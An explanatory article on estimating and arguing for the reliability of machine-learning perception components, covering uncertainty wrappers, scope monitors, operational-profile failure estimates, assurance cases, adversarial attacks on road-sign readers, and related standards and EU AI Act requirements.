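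A single failure rate helps someone decide whether to deploy a system, but a car approaching a sign needs an estimate of how reliable its current reading of that sign is. In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed a separate program that produces this estimate in five steps, without looking inside the model.

1. The developer lists quality factors, such as rain, darkness and the distance to the sign, and finds a way to measure each one in use. A rain sensor can measure rain, for example.
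2. The developer runs the model on training images and records the quality factors and whether each answer was right. From these records, an algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is it raining?" that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates. Each final group is called a leaf.
3. The developer sorts a second, representative set of images with the same tree and counts the errors in each leaf. The tree was not built from these images, so the counts do not flatter it.
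4. For each leaf, the program computes an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
5. In use, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the leaf and reports its limit. It also checks whether the system is still within its intended scope.

With invented counts and 99% confidence, steps 3 and 4 might give the following.

| Leaf | Images | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
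|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sign close | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Dry, sign far away | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.3% |
| Rain | 200 | 12 | 6% | 11% |

The limit for rain is nearly twice the measured rate because it rests on only 200 images. Averaged over all 6,200 images, the limits are 1.2%, while the model got only 0.7% wrong. The limits are higher because each one includes a margin for uncertainty about its leaf's true error rate. The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 100 leaves, about one limit could be too low.

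For the scope check, Kläs and Sembach assume that an answer outside the intended scope is never correct, because nobody can collect a representative sample of cases outside it. If the wrapper estimates a 98% probability that the system is within scope, and the leaf's limit is 0.4%, the combined limit is 1 − 0.98 × 0.996, or 2.4%.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the result with three readings of a speed-limit sign showing 50, giving an upper bound on the uncertainty of each at 99.99% confidence. At a location in Germany, the bound is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain of 7 mm per hour. At coordinates in New York, it is 100%, so the reading can't be relied on.

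Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to a series of frames, where it uses the number of frames that agree with the majority answer and how certain each was. They required at least 200 images in every leaf and used 99.9% confidence. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could limit the uncertainty to 0.72%, although the model misread nearly 8% of single frames. A leaf of 200 images could not support that figure, because even with no errors its limit at that confidence would be 3.4%. Reaching 0.72% takes about 960 images without an error.

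They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of the separate frames. Three frames with an uncertainty of 8% each would have a joint uncertainty of 0.05%. This made the system far too confident, because multiplying assumes that the frames fail independently.

A similar problem may affect the wrapper's limits. Its calibration images came from 392 series of photographs, each used 28 times with different weather. If the program treats all these images as independent, as the usual formula for an error rate does, the true confidence is lower than 99.9%. The same problem may affect a medical example. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used 2.3 million measurements from only 33 blood donors to calibrate wrappers for a model that identifies types of blood cell. The large number of measurements helps little if the next patient's blood differs from that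 of all 33 donors.

The medical study also shows how to turn uncertainties for individual cells into limits on a count. Suppose the model labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1%, and 9,000 cells as something else, each with an uncertainty of 0.1%. The reported range is then 990 to 1,009 lymphocytes. A doctor can judge from the width of that range whether the count is good enough for a diagnosis.

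A decision tree's uncertainty estimates jump at its thresholds. If one threshold is a pedestrian distance of 15 metres, the estimate may change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising, but they need more computation and are harder for an expert to check.

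Researchers from Fraunhofer IESE, which developed the method, took part in all these studies. Neither the traffic-sign study nor the medical one included a scope check, because all of their data lay within the intended scope. The studies therefore provide much stronger evidence for the wrapper's estimates within that scope than for its ability to detect conditions outside it.

### Detecting a departure from scope

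The simplest scope monitors compare a few measurements, such as a car's position, its speed and the temperature, with fixed limits. Such a monitor would not have detected Germany's new signs in 2017, because the car's position in Germany would still have been within the limits.

Another approach, SafeML (Aslansefat and colleagues, 2020), measures how far the distribution of a batch of recent inputs is from that of the training images. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If 10% of training images and 40% of recent ones are darker than a certain level, the two distributions differ by 30 percentage points at that level. The distance is the largest such difference at any level. When it is too large, the system can collect more data or hand over to a person.

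The monitor needs a batch of inputs, so it detects a week of fog better than one strange image. It compares only inputs, so it misses concept shift, such as a familiar sign taking on a new meaning. A large distance doesn't always mean more errors, because a change in background colour may not affect the model's predictions.

Any monitor that stops the system from answering gives up some availability in return for safety. In the traffic-sign example:

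| The system stops answering in | Signs it still reads | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 1.39% |
| Snow | 97% | 0.97% |
| Snow and glare | 92% | 0.70% |

These figures assume that the monitor never misses a condition or raises a false alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a driving monitor for both kinds of mistake, with a penalty for each error it misses and a loss of availability for each unnecessary intervention. Even that monitor relies on a separate one to detect when the car has left its intended scope.

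A system can also use uncertainty to choose its actions. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate a range for each perception error rate. From these ranges and the observations so far, their system calculates a cautious set of probability estimates for the possible states of the world, and uses it to block actions that could violate safety. If the true error rates lie within the ranges, every action the system allows meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. The ranges hold only for conditions like those in the labelled data, so a change in conditions can invalidate this guarantee too.

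### Using noise tests as well as test images

The weighted sum treats each test image as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues also ask how reliably the model classifies slightly different versions of the image. They apply the same formula to very small regions, which they call cells:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that the correct label is the same throughout each one.
2. Estimate how often future inputs will fall into each cell. This needs data from the intended use, but no labels.
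3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. For rare failures, a tester can use a more efficient estimator such as multilevel splitting.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

The errors in step 3 must be measured against the correct label, not the model's own answer. The table gives results for points on a square, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

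| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the square, most errors were near the middle, where points were also most common, so weighting raised the estimate. On MNIST, weighting lowered the estimate by two thirds, which shows how misleading an unweighted average of robustness can be.

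The estimate for the square is still suspiciously low. If the test points come from the same distribution as future ones, as the method assumes, the test error of 1.80% is already a direct estimate of the failure rate. The method's estimate is probably lower because many cells contain no labelled point. In those cells, the method treats the model's majority answer as correct, so a cell that the model gets completely wrong counts as error-free. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

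The published confidence limit doesn't fit the other figures either. For the square, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%. With that variance, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.88%. The published limit would be right if the column headed "variance" contained standard deviations.

Images add another difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues estimated frequencies from compressed versions of the images, tested only the most common cells and gave no confidence limits. The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23% also depends on treating every small change to an image as equally likely. A good camera might produce much milder changes, which would lower the failure rate.

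In a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues test a random sample of regions around the collected images instead of the most common cells. They then weight each region by its estimated frequency. If the images were collected in proportion to use, this counts frequency twice. Suppose 90 of 100 images show clear weather and 10 show fog, and each clear region gets a weight of 0.9 and each fog region 0.1. Fog then makes up 1 of 82 units of weight, or 1.2%, although it makes up 10% of use. A plain average over the sampled regions would avoid this.

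The basic idea of weighting local error rates by how often each kind of input occurs still holds. But because of these problems, the method gives only a rough indication for images, not a figure that a regulator could rely on.

### From a failure rate to a safety argument

Most misread signs cause no harm, so an error rate of 1.39% per sign can't be read as an accident rate. Dong and colleagues connect error rates to accident rates with an assurance case, a structured argument in which each safety claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence. Engineers list the ways the whole system could become dangerous and use a fault tree to work out which combinations of component failures would cause each one. They then set a target failure rate for the model that is low enough for the system to meet its own target. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the whole system with human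 performance or with existing systems that don't use machine learning.

Suppose a car drives through a stop sign only if the model misreads the sign and the car's map doesn't show it. The map lacks 2% of stop signs. If the two failures are independent and the model misreads 1.39% of stop signs, the car drives through about one stop sign in 3,600. Reducing this to one in 100,000 would require the model to misread no more than 0.05% of stop signs.

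The map also makes the claim much easier to test. Showing an error rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent signs without an error, while testing the whole system for a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. But the smaller test is enough only if the model and the map fail independently. Temporary signs at roadworks are often missing from maps, and they may also be dirty or badly placed, so the two may well fail on the same signs.

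### Why attacks need a separate argument

Suppose the model's robust accuracy is 70%, so an attacker within the budget could make it misread 30% of signs. To add a row for attacks to the table of conditions, we need their frequency as well as this 30% error rate, and there is no equivalent of a weather record to estimate it from. The frequency of attacks depends on what people would gain from them, and it may jump from almost zero to thousands a day when someone publishes a method that works.

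The 30% would not be the right error rate either, because an attacker does not choose signs at random. If he needs to alter any one of ten signs along a route, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 97%. Cutting the share of vulnerable signs to 10% lowers his chance only to 65%. Robust accuracy is an average over randomly chosen images, so it is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker succeeds. Dong and colleagues also consider averages of worst-case measures often misleading as descriptions of a whole model, because perfect worst-case robustness requires withstanding every perturbation of every input, which is very rarely achievable.

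Some systems have a record of attacks. A spam filter receives thousands of hostile messages every day, and its operator can measure what share gets through. That share is a real failure rate and belongs in the overall estimate, but a figure measured in one month describes only that month's attacks. Attackers, unlike natural conditions such as fog, will change their methods when the filter improves.

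For most systems, the developer needs a separate argument for each plausible attack. If someone might put stickers on road signs, the developer should state which stickers the attacker could use, what the attacker knows about the model, and how often an adaptive attack within those limits succeeds. The developer should also explain what the car would do after misreading the sign, and how the manufacturer would detect the attack and correct the model. A certificate can support one step of this argument if its radius covers the attack. The conclusion is a limit on the harm if someone attacks in this way, so the developer doesn't have to guess how often anyone will try.

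### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that become dangerous without a broken component, for example because a camera system misreads a sign in glare. Manufacturers following it identify the conditions that can trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk in known dangerous situations, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They have to justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. An operational profile and a limit on unlisted conditions are suitable evidence that a vehicle meets those criteria. The standard leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, which is consistent with excluding them from the failure rate.

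The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove properties over a whole range of inputs. Neither part sets a failure rate that a system must achieve. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification available since January 2024, covers uncertainty estimates for machine learning. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the specification lists requirements for such estimates and gives uncertainty wrappers as one example of how to meet them. The institute helped write the specification, and Kläs was deputy chairman of the group.

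Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings, for example through backup systems. A separate paragraph requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. The attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

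These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.
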